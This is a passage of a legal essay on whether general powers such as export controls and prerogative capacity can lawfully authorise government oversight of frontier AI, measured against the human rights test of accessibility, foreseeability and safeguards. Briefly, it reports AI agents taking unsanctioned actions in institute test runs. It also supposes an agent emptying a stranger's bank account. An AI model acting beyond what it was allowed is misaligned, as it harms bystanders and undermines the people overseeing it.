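# Whether General Legal Powers Can Legitimately Authorise Frontier AI Deployment and Oversight

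## General legal powers over AI and the human rights test of lawfulness

Governments use, restrict and inspect advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often under laws passed for other purposes. An official may want to use a powerful AI model to process immigration files, stop a company from offering one to customers abroad, or test one before its release, and find that no statute in force mentions AI. The official's lawyers can usually still cite some legal basis, such as an export-control act, a purchasing regulation or a police power that predates computers. If the official's act limits somebody's rights, human rights law also requires that the people affected can find the rule behind it and foresee roughly how officials will apply it, and that the rule comes with protection against abuse.

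### General powers and dedicated legislation

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time. A *general power* is a legal power that was not written for AI. *Dedicated legislation* is a statute about AI, or about one use of it, that sets out who may do what and within what limits.

General powers over AI come from general statutes, purchasing rules and agency discretion. Export-control law is an example of a general statute. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before foreign nationals could use two of its Claude models. The department most likely acted under a 2018 export-control act, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Purchasing rules let a government decide whom it buys from and on what terms, and earlier in 2026 US officials tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain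 risk". Agency discretion is the choice that a broad power leaves to officials, as when an English police force decides where to use live facial recognition.

These sources overlap, since an export statute also leaves the agency considerable discretion. Distinguishing them is still useful because they differ in how much the public can see. A legislature debates a statute in public, but only the parties may know the terms of a contract, and the public may see only the result of a discretionary decision.

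The official's position is quite different where dedicated legislation exists. The European Union's 2024 AI Act already applies in part and, after amendments in 2026, will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to do so, order corrective measures, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

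EU officials can cite a specific article of the AI Act when they inspect a frontier model, but police forces and welfare agencies have less to cite when they want to use one. The Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which cover much of policing, migration control and public benefits, do not apply until 2 December 2027, and even then they will regulate such uses rather than authorise them. The Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses. The legal authority for all of these uses still comes mostly from older, more general law.

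*California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is narrower. A frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, and the Act gives nobody the power to block a release. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say this approach trusts companies to design their own risk management while public bodies verify their claims, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California has since added laws on independent audits of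 AI. The governor's office presents these as the first such standards in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

None of this has much effect at the federal level. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Congress has passed no equivalent law, so federal officials who want to restrict or inspect a frontier model have to rely on general powers.

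Dedicated legislation also becomes outdated. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer. Under the statute's wording, those are not frontier models, so the duty to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model does not apply to them. The legislature expected this kind of problem. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and it must consider how far a developer can tell, before training begins, whether the statute will cover it. That consideration can conflict with accuracy, because a definition based on capability would have covered the Claude models, but a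 developer could not be sure in advance whether it would cover a new model.

### Three separate questions

Suppose an agency orders a developer to withdraw a model, and the developer calls the order unlawful. The complaint could turn on any of these questions:

1. Did the agency have the power to give the order under domestic law?
2. Does the law that confers the power have the required quality? Could people find it and foresee its use, and does it protect them against arbitrary use?
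3. Did the order serve a legitimate aim, and was it necessary and proportionate to that aim?

A ban can be lawful under domestic law, rest on law of adequate quality, and still breach the European Convention on Human Rights. This happened in *Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom* (1979), the case that founded the European test. In the early 1970s, British families were suing Distillers, the company that had marketed the drug thalidomide. In 1972 an English court forbade the *Sunday Times* to publish a draft article on the affair while claims were pending. The Court of Appeal lifted the ban, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, restored and widened it. The newspaper took the matter to the European Court of Human Rights, where the government argued that it was enough for the ban to accord with English law. The judges separately examined the quality of the English law of contempt and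 found it adequate. They then decided, by eleven votes to nine, that the ban was not necessary and therefore breached the Convention.

In *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1983), a case about prisoners' letters, nobody disputed that the prison authorities had followed English law. The European Court of Human Rights still held that stopping some of the letters was not "in accordance with the law". When the court assessed what prisoners could foresee, it disregarded internal orders that prisoners had no access to.

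A power authorises an act *lawfully* if the act falls within it. It authorises the act *legitimately* only if the law behind the power also has the quality that human rights law requires, and officials use the power in a necessary and proportionate way. Confusing these requirements can favour either the government or the developer. Evidence that a model is dangerous may help a government argue that its action was necessary, but it does not make an obscure rule more accessible. Similarly, a developer can prove that an order was foolish without proving that the agency lacked the power to give it.

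### The Sunday Times test and what later cases added

Under the human rights test of lawfulness, an *interference*, meaning an act of the state that limits a protected right and so needs justification, must first have a *legal basis*, meaning a rule of domestic law on which the official relies. The rule need not be a statute. In *Sunday Times*, the law of contempt of court was judge-made common law, and the judges recognised that excluding unwritten law would undermine the whole legal system of a common-law state. The newspaper itself argued that legislation was necessary only where the common law was too uncertain. The absence of an AI statute therefore does not by itself settle whether an interference involving AI is lawful.

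Paragraph 49 of the judgment sets two conditions. The first is *accessibility*, which means people must have "an indication that is adequate in the circumstances" of the legal rules that apply to a given case. The second is *foreseeability*. A rule must be precise enough for people to regulate their conduct by foreseeing, with legal advice if need be and "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances", what a given action may entail. The judges added that nobody can achieve absolute certainty, and that pursuing it can make law too rigid to keep pace with changing circumstances. Many laws are therefore vague, and practice has to settle what they mean. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is a fair example of the kind of rigidity the judges described.

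The European Court of Human Rights did not apply the foreseeability requirement very strictly in *Sunday Times*. Some of the Law Lords had relied on a principle against prejudging pending cases, and the newspaper complained that this principle had never before decided a comparable English case. The Court admitted to doubts about how precisely English law had formulated it. But a standard legal encyclopaedia contained passages pointing towards the principle, and the paper's editor had received legal advice that the new article differed in kind from earlier ones. It was enough that the publisher could foresee a risk. The case gives limited support to a government that applies an old rule to AI for the first time, because the newspaper's lawyers had decades of contempt cases to read and a developer's lawyers may have no comparable case law.

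The judges had described accessibility and foreseeability as "two of the requirements" that flow from the Convention's wording, leaving room for others. Later judgments added *safeguards* against arbitrary use, meaning limits on a power and checks on its exercise, such as criteria, authorisation, records, independent review and remedies. *Right to Privacy*, a chapter in an open textbook from the University of Groningen, reproduces the safeguards requirement as stated in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a facial recognition case. When the state collects and processes personal data, the law must contain clear and detailed rules on the scope of the measure, and minimum safeguards on matters such as duration, storage, third-party access and destruction. Accessibility, foreseeability and safeguards together are what lawyers call the *quality of law*. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention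 on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a guide to both treaties in the context of AI, keeps the whole sequence unchanged: a clear basis in domestic law, public access, foreseeability, freedom from arbitrariness with procedural safeguards, and then legitimate aim and necessity.

The requirement of lawfulness applies even when an official meant well and the act did some good. The oldest reason is that people have to plan. A company deciding whether to train a model, or a claimant deciding what to tell a welfare office, can take account only of rules they can discover. A power without limits also encourages its holder to decide by convenience or favour, and gives junior staff no guidance on how to apply it. Finally, a judge reviewing a decision needs a standard to measure it against. If the rule amounts to "the agency may do what it thinks fit", almost any decision complies with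 it, and a right of appeal is of little use.

Van der Sloot (2020), in *The Quality of Law*, traces how a modest doctrine requiring rules to be accessible and foreseeable became a means of reviewing legislation itself. For most of its history the Court examined what officials and national courts had done to a particular applicant. In surveillance cases since late 2015, it has at times accepted complaints about a law in the abstract and checked that law against a long list of minimum requirements. In van der Sloot's phrase, this makes it something like a "European Constitutional Court" for privacy. This change raises a real democratic worry, because international judges end up advising elected legislatures on drafting. The worry has less force for general powers over AI, because usually no legislature has considered the matter. A judge who finds such a power inadequate sends the question back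 to the legislature without overruling any choice it made about AI.

### Where the test binds

The European Convention binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom. The Council is separate from the EU. The Convention's English text uses "prescribed by law" for restrictions on freedom of expression and "in accordance with the law" for interference with privacy, but the French text uses one phrase for both, and the judges read them together. Companies can bring some claims, as the publisher of the *Sunday Times* did, which is relevant to frontier developers. However, van der Sloot notes that the European Court of Human Rights is very hesitant to let companies rely on the right to privacy. How the judges will treat AI is still partly guesswork. The Court's *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by its registry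 that does not bind the judges, described both regulation and case law on AI as still in their initial stages.

Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a Charter right to be provided for by law, respect the essence of the right, and be proportionate. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. The Commission's new powers to inspect models are therefore subject to it, even though they come from a statute written for AI.

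The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the treaty with the widest reach. Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, reads "arbitrary" to include some interference that domestic law permits, and expects legislation to specify in detail when officials may interfere. Article 19 allows restrictions on expression only if they are "provided by law". The Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) sets a test for this close to the one in *Sunday Times*. The rule must be precise and open to the public, and it must guide officials without giving them "unfettered discretion". The state must show the legal basis for a restriction. States may also apply restrictions only for the purposes for which they were prescribed, so a government relying on a general power would have to justify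 using a rule made for one purpose to pursue another. General comments are not binding in themselves, but they carry weight as the Committee's considered reading of the treaty.

The United States, home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is bound by the Covenant but not by the European Convention. When it ratified the Covenant in 1992, it declared that the substantive articles are not self-executing, so nobody can enforce them directly in a US court. It has also never accepted the procedure that allows individuals to complain to the Committee. It signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI on the day that treaty opened for signature in September 2024, but has not ratified it and so is not bound by its terms.

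American judges address the same problems through their own doctrines. They ask whether an agency stayed within its statute and gave adequate reasons, whether a law is too vague to give people fair notice, and, under the *major questions doctrine*, whether Congress clearly authorised a decision of vast economic or political importance. These doctrines only partly overlap with the *Sunday Times* test, and a US court could uphold an order based on rules that the people affected had no way to read. The test is therefore a standard for assessing American practice. Failing it does not make an order void in US law, and an order can pass it but still exceed what Congress allowed. The Covenant's own requirements, however, bind every branch of the US government under international law, even though no American court will enforce them directly.

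## When a state needs a legal basis, and what can supply one

The Convention requires a legal basis for a government's actions involving AI only when they interfere with someone's rights. A ministry that edits its press releases with a chatbot limits nobody's rights, so the Convention does not require one. A lawyer therefore has to start by working out whose right an official act limits, and how.

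### Who can complain of an interference

People on whom a public body uses AI usually have the simplest case. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, and according to the Council of Europe's guidance on AI in law enforcement, a police force or security service interferes with that right merely by storing or releasing data about somebody's private life. Surveillance of an individual is generally an interference too. People do not always have to prove that officials looked at their own data. In *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), the government admitted tapping one telephone call of James Malone, a man suspected of receiving stolen goods, but would not say whether it had tapped others. The judges held that a system of secret interception was an interference in itself, whatever officials had done with Malone's calls. The same argument could help people who suspect that an immigration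 office secretly runs files like theirs through a model.

An order to withdraw or change a model affects its developer's property and perhaps its freedom of expression. Companies can hold both rights, and property includes intellectual property, according to the Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The property claim is fairly strong if an order stops a company from selling a model it has already built. The expression claim depends much more on what the order requires. An order to change how a model answers questions about an election looks like a restriction on speech, while an order to fix a flaw that lets strangers steal passwords has little to do with speech.

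Users who lose access can rely on the freedom to receive information, which Article 10 protects along with the freedom to impart it. But in *Akdeniz v. Turkey* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from a user of two blocked music-streaming sites because he could find music elsewhere. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), it accepted a complaint from three law academics who had lost access to YouTube, which they used actively and had no real equivalent for. Somebody who loses one of several similar chatbots is closer to the music listener, while a biologist whose research depends on the only model capable of it is closer to the academics.

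An interference is harder to find when a company chooses to withhold a product. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith blames regulatory friction. Even if that is right, the users who waited could complain only about the regulation, because no official ordered the delay.

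Bystanders are in a different position. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, empties a stranger's bank account, and no regulator had any power over the agent. The state has not interfered with the stranger's rights, because a private product did the damage and the state did nothing, but its failure to act can still breach the Convention.

### When a voluntary test becomes an order

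If a developer freely agrees to what officials ask, the state does not interfere with the developer's rights. Much government testing of frontier models works this way. The developer hands over a model before release, and officials examine it without citing a legal power because they have not ordered anything. A developer may also postpone a release because an official asked. Whether that request interferes with the developer's rights depends on whether the developer could have refused.

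The UK Supreme Court accepted such an arrangement in *New College London* (2013). British colleges needed a licence as "sponsors" before they could bring in students from abroad, and the Home Office set the conditions in guidance. Two institutions lost their status after the Home Secretary changed the guidance, according to Administrative Law Matters' *I contract, therefore I am*. Lord Sumption accepted that the minister could not adopt coercive measures, or infringe anybody's legal rights, without specific statutory authority. But he held that the scheme was not coercive, because taking part was voluntary and gave colleges substantial advantages.

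That is formally correct, but a college that depends on foreign students' fees has little choice. The European Court of Human Rights paid more attention to this kind of pressure in *Deweer v. Belgium* (1980). A prosecutor ordered a butcher accused of overcharging to close his shop until a criminal court ruled or he paid a fairly modest settlement. He paid, and so gave up his trial, but the court held that constraint had tainted his decision. The US Supreme Court dealt with pressure on private companies in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). A New York regulator had allegedly told an insurer that she would be less interested in pursuing its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that officials may try to persuade but may not threaten adverse action to suppress speech.

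None of these cases concerned AI, but they suggest some criteria. A *known penalty for refusal* is a warning sign. It exists when the official who asks, or a colleague, has a power that could seriously hurt the company, and the company has reason to connect that power with the request, even if nobody states the threat. *Past punishment of others* is stronger evidence because it shows that the government is willing to use the power. A *real option to decline* points the other way, and the best proof of it is a company that refused and carried on as before. The wording of the request matters less, since an official can make a threat in a polite letter.

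By these criteria, British testing has so far been voluntary, because companies are free to refuse access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make companies share models, and that its early access to them has been under threat.

The American position is harder to judge. The Commerce Department contains both the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement, and the bureau that administers export controls. The department's June 2026 licence requirement for two Claude models would count as past punishment only if officials had imposed it because Anthropic refused something. But other developers may not know the motive and may be cautious anyway. The same doubt applies to the federal government's voluntary framework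 for reviewing models. It is even harder to classify a government's refusal to award contracts, because no company has a general right to sell to the state.

If the developer had no real choice, the state needs a legal basis for the request just as it would for an order. Such a request can also be harder to challenge than an order, because a court can review a written order, while an implied threat may leave the developer with nothing to appeal against.

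### When the state has no law at all

In March 1999 somebody placed a sexual advertisement on an internet dating site in the name of a twelve-year-old Finnish boy, with a link to his picture. A man wrote to the boy offering to meet. The internet provider refused to tell the police who had placed the advertisement, and the Helsinki District Court held that it had no power to order disclosure, because Finnish law lifted the confidentiality of telecommunications only for certain offences, which did not include calumny, the offence in this case.

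In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for the boy. It found that Finland had failed in a *positive obligation*, a duty to act to protect someone's rights, in this case against another private person, rather than interfering with his private life itself. The government argued that calumny was already a crime and that the boy could seek damages from the company that ran the site. The judges replied that an offence deters few people if nobody can identify the offender, and that compensation from a third party was not enough. They held that the legislature was responsible for reconciling the protection of victims with the confidentiality that internet users expect, and that in 1999 it had not done so. A law allowing courts to order disclosure took effect in 2004, too late to help him.

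The Finnish courts had refused to invent a power, as the lawfulness test requires. The fault lay with the legislature, which had not created one. A positive obligation therefore requires the state to make the law its officials need, and does not let them act without it. That law need not be specific to one technology. When the judges compared legislation across Europe, they noted that some countries had only general provisions on producing documents, which could in practice extend to internet subscribers' data, and did not criticise those countries for it.

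How much oversight of AI this duty requires depends partly on what a government knows. In *K.U.* the judges accepted that the duty must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden" and that they should consider the social context of the time. But by 1999 it was well known that criminals could exploit internet anonymity, and the Council of Europe had been recommending powers over service providers since 1995. Governments can hardly claim to be unaware of AI's risks now. Over four days in July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs of AI agents, though it identified no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

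The Council of Europe's handbook calls for mandatory human rights due diligence, effective regulation, and oversight throughout the life of an AI system. Existing case law gives this some support. A state can be responsible if it knew or should have known of a real risk and failed to take a reasonably available measure that had a real prospect of preventing or reducing the harm. But the handbook is guidance for officials, and it acknowledges that states generally have wide latitude in regulating business. That latitude shrinks as the threat to people's rights becomes more serious.

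The duty probably supports a few narrow measures much more strongly than a general licensing system. *K.U.* concerned a vulnerable child, a familiar type of crime and a single missing power. The nearest equivalents for AI are powers to find out who was running an agent that caused serious harm, to obtain its records, and to give the victim a remedy. Compulsory incident reporting is a plausible extension, because in cases about dangerous activities the European Court has required procedures for identifying shortcomings and errors.

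A duty to test every frontier model before release is much harder to derive. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing. He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that British rules could restrict access to foreign models. A court would probably leave that judgment to the government for now, but might not if there were good evidence that testing would have prevented deaths.

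### What counts as law

British governments lost two cases in Strasbourg because they had relied on official practice where the Convention requires law. Malone had first sued in England and lost. Rees (1979), then Home Secretary, told Parliament that the English judge had found that telephone tapping under a minister's warrant was not illegal. The judge had also pointed out that the restrictions and safeguards were only administrative practice.

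The practice had strengths. Official reports described it to the public, a minister signed each warrant, and published figures showed that warrants were relatively few. The government also argued that a 1969 statute had turned the main conditions into law. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless held that nobody could tell with reasonable certainty which parts of the system were legal rules and which ministers could change as they liked. Since 1969 the government had twice widened the meaning of "serious crime", one of the conditions for a warrant, without going to Parliament. The tapping was therefore lawful in England but not "in accordance with the law" under the Convention. Parliament responded with the Interception of Communications Act 1985. According to Barnett, the Act made intentional interception a crime and let a minister issue warrants on stated grounds, such as preventing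 or detecting serious crime.

*Malone* also dealt with a practice that resembles voluntary cooperation by AI companies. The Post Office, which then ran the telephone system, sometimes told the police which numbers a customer had dialled. The police could not normally demand this information, but no rule stopped the Post Office from providing it on request. The judges held that releasing it without the customer's consent was an interference. They found no legal rules on the practice apart from "the simple absence of prohibition", so it too breached the Convention.

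The Post Office was a public body, so the parallel with a private developer is not exact. But a developer that gives officials its users' conversations for a safety test can consent only for itself. Officials who collect and store those conversations still need a legal basis with respect to the users.

Written guidelines also failed to supply a legal basis in *Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2000), another European Court of Human Rights case. In January 1993 police in South Yorkshire hid a microphone in the home of a man they suspected of dealing in heroin, and recorded a visitor, Sultan Khan, admitting his part in a drug import. Home Office guidelines from 1984 allowed such devices only if a chief constable or assistant chief constable approved, the crime was serious, and normal methods had failed or were unlikely to succeed. These limits were sensible, but the guidelines were not legally binding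 and the public had no direct access to them, so the court held that no domestic law regulated the devices. When the case was before the House of Lords, Lord Nolan had called the lack of a statutory system "astonishing".

Khan gained little by winning. The judges found that his trial had been fair, even though the recording was the only evidence against him, and they awarded him no compensation for the breach of his privacy. Officials may therefore keep what they obtained without a proper legal basis, which weakens their incentive to ask for legislation.

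A department's internal policy on how staff may use AI has the same weakness as the 1984 guidelines unless some rule of law makes it binding. Guidance is still useful where a law already exists. In *Silver*, the European Court accepted that a law need not contain every detailed procedure, as long as it indicates the scope of the discretion it gives.

### The claim that ministers may do whatever a private person may do

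Another possible source of authority for British ministers is the Crown's ordinary capacity as a legal person, which lets it sign contracts, hire staff and publish information as any company can. Lawyers sometimes call this the "third source", after statute and the royal prerogative, the special powers that the Crown has kept from the past.

The government has sometimes claimed wider powers than this. In 1945 its chief legislative drafter, Sir Granville Ram, advised departments to consult statutes to find out what they are forbidden to do, not what they are allowed to do. The Treasury later cited his memorandum for a "Ram doctrine", under which ministers can do anything a natural person can do unless legislation limits it. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The pre-emption of Parliament* (2013) rejected this doctrine as inaccurate. Ministers must respect human rights law, the existing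 rights and significant interests of private persons, and the rules on public money, and judges can review whether they acted rationally. If a statute already covers the subject, ministers must use it.

How much power remains is uncertain. In *ex parte C* (2000), the Court of Appeal let the Health Secretary keep a list of people considered unsuitable to work with children, although no statute provided for one. The judges reasoned that a private person could have kept such a list and that keeping it did not in itself interfere with anybody's rights. In a later case, Lord Justice Carnwath followed that decision because it was binding, but he doubted it. He thought comparing the Crown with a private person was unhelpful, because government may act only for public purposes. Another judge on the same panel expressly distanced himself from those remarks.

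The constitutional lawyer Mark Elliott defends a narrower version in *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the “third source”* (Public Law for Everyone, 2013). He argues that ministers need special authority only for acts that would otherwise break the law or infringe someone's legal rights. He finds Lord Sumption's reasoning in *New College London* confused because Lord Sumption traced the sponsorship scheme to a power implied in the immigration statute, then applied limits that make better sense for the third source.

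Even the narrow version cannot justify an interference under the Convention. A power that exists because nothing forbids it contains no rules on when or how officials may use it, and the European Court rejected such a power as a legal basis in the part of *Malone* about dialled numbers. The list in *ex parte C* would face the same objection today if nothing else supported it, since the Court treats storing data about private life as an interference. A minister can therefore rely on the third source to buy a frontier model and have staff draft speeches with it, but needs some other legal basis to run benefit claimants' files through it. Local councils cannot use the third source, because they have only the powers that statutes give them.

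### What the British and American testing institutes can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needs little legal authority for its work. Spending public money, hiring experts and testing a model with its developer's permission interfere with nobody's rights, as long as the tests do not use other people's data. The UK government justified creating the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, on the ground that only governments can run evaluations that depend on very sensitive national security knowledge (*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*). AISI says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By April 2026 it had tested over 30 models, according to a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

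Voluntary cooperation is limited because a company can refuse. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stressed in November that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or learn of an incident, or that anybody will act when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

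Ministers have been reluctant to go that far. When an MP asked whether AISI would receive statutory powers, Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should supervise most AI systems at the point of use. But the government has asked Parliament for power where it wants to coerce companies. In August 2026 it proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the minister would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order.

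In October the government added a clause on AI to the same bill. Smith describes it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that do not comply. It could apply to a developer whose model an energy company or data centre uses. Detailed rules would follow in secondary legislation after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. If the powers come into force, AISI's requests will be harder to describe as voluntary, because developers will know that ministers can punish a refusal. The powers would supply the legal basis that coercion needs, but the quality of that basis would depend largely on that secondary legislation, which has not yet been written.

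CAISI has a different legal footing, because an American federal agency has no equivalent of the Crown's ordinary capacity and can generally do only what Congress has authorised. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which carries out research and develops standards but does not regulate companies. In August 2024, as the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, it again described CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary.

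An agreement of this kind gives CAISI no authority over a developer that has not signed one. Without a statute, CAISI could not demand a model, search a company's records or delay a release. Export controls do not give it these powers, because another bureau administers them and they restrict transfers to foreigners, not domestic releases as such. The UK and US governments have also agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. That agreement does not expand either institute's authority over developers, so an institute that has a model only by permission still needs the developer's consent to share it.

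## Whether an old statute reaches a new technology

Officials without an AI statute often argue that an older law is worded broadly enough to cover what they want to do, and they are sometimes right. The European Court of Human Rights accepts technology-neutral laws, so a legal power can cover satellite tracking or a language model without mentioning either. But the wording must still give people some idea of what officials may do, and two cases about police trackers show roughly how specific it must be.

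### The same tracker under two laws

In 1995 German police suspected Bernhard Uzun and an accomplice of planting bombs for a far-left group. The two men found and destroyed transmitters hidden in the accomplice's car, so in December officers built in a GPS receiver that could locate the car once a minute. It stayed there until the men were arrested in February 1996. A court later sentenced Uzun to 13 years in prison for attempted murder and causing explosions.

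The police relied on a clause that the German parliament passed in 1992. The clause allowed the use of "other special technical means intended for the purpose of surveillance" to establish facts or find a suspect, if the offence was serious and other methods were less promising. Uzun objected that the legislature could not have meant methods unknown to it, and that nobody could tell which future devices the phrase would cover.

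In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected Uzun's complaint. The German clause at issue stood between a provision on secret photographs and one on recording private speech, so it evidently covered methods that were neither visual nor acoustic. It also mentioned finding a suspect's whereabouts, which GPS does. Every German court in the case had read it this way. The judges borrowed a principle from criminal law that lets courts clarify a rule case by case, as long as the result fits the essence of the rule and people could reasonably have foreseen it.

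The judges also gave weight to safeguards, since German courts could review the tracking afterwards and exclude the evidence if it was unlawful. The statute set no time limit, but the courts checked that the length of the tracking was proportionate. The judges declined to apply their stricter rules on telephone tapping because a car's location reveals less about a person than a conversation does. This limits how far *Uzun* supports governments' use of AI, since using a model to read a suspect's messages is much closer to tapping a telephone than to tracking a car.

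Germany's own Constitutional Court had allowed laws that did not exclude new techniques, on condition that the legislature watched technical progress and added protection if necessary. From November 2000 German law required a judge's approval for systematic observation lasting more than a month.

French police used the same technology in June 2010 to follow a car that Mohamed Ben Faiza and others were using to import drugs from the Netherlands. An investigating judge had approved the tracker under Article 81 of the code of criminal procedure, which let him carry out any investigative act he considered useful for establishing the truth. The Paris Court of Appeal admitted that the code did not expressly provide for GPS tracking, but held that Article 81 was enough. France's highest criminal court agreed and found the law foreseeable.

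In *Ben Faiza v. France* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It found Article 81 far more general than the German clause, and in 1990 it had already held the article inadequate for telephone tapping. French case law could not make up for this, because the highest court first considered GPS tracking in its ruling against Ben Faiza. Neither the article nor the cases set out safeguards against abuse.

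The French investigators had been more careful than the Germans in some respects. An independent judge had ordered the tracking for one month and given reasons, whereas a German prosecutor had ordered it without a fixed limit. But Article 81 required none of this, so another judge could have been less careful. By the time of the judgment, France had passed a tracking law (in March 2014) and its government had conceded that the earlier practice rested on very general provisions.

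The German clause described a type of method and its purpose, while Article 81 described only a goal. By the same reasoning, a statute that lets an agency compare photographs by automated means probably covers a new model that compares them better, but one that lets it take any step useful for detecting fraud probably does not cover having a model read claimants' private messages. An old provision can still be enough if it describes the kind of measure being used. In another part of Ben Faiza's case, the police had obtained records of the phone masts his calls had used, and the European Court found no breach because the French code expressly let prosecutors demand documents, including computer records.

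### Powers over content and powers over platforms

A statute can also fall short because it covers only part of what officials want to control. Turkish law allowed a judge to block internet publications if there were sufficient grounds to suspect that their content amounted to certain offences. In 2009 a criminal court in Denizli used this power against a website accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The site was hosted on Google Sites, a service for creating websites. The telecommunications directorate asked the court to block the whole service, and the court agreed. Ahmet Yıldırım, who published his academic work on an unrelated site there, could no longer reach his own pages.

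In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that the complete block of Google Sites was not foreseeable under the statute. Nobody had questioned the legality of Yıldırım's site or of Google Sites, so the statute's blocking power did not cover either. The Turkish judges had also accepted the directorate's word that only a complete block would work, and the statute did not require them to consider anything narrower.

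In *Cengiz*, three law academics challenged an Ankara court's 2008 order blocking all of YouTube because of ten videos. Turkey had no technology for filtering individual pages on foreign websites, so officials enforced orders against single pages by blocking whole sites. The European Court found that no provision had allowed a court to block all of YouTube, and it did not treat the lack of filtering technology as a reason to read the power more widely. Turkey later passed a provision allowing such blocks under certain conditions.

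Judge Paul Lemmens agreed with the result in *Cengiz* but complained that his colleagues had not made their reason clear. They could have meant that the order had no legal basis, that it went beyond its legal basis, or that the provision was too vague. He thought the provision was a legal basis for blocking particular content and that the Ankara court had exceeded it. The distinction matters for AI because the remedies differ. A court can confine the regulator to its power if it uses a power over illegal outputs to switch off a whole model, but the legislature has to rewrite a power that is too vague.

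Like the academics, Yıldırım could complain even though the order did not target him. An order addressed to one frontier developer can likewise cut off millions of customers.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations. On 12 June it received an *is-informed letter* from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, which is a notice that one company now needs a licence for a given export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China.

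This letter was much broader. Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a "foreign person" inside the United States, including its own foreign staff. The requirement would last until the department changed it in another letter, and a breach could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide. As in the Turkish cases, a technical obstacle turned a limited restriction into a complete one, though here the company, not the government, cut off all access.

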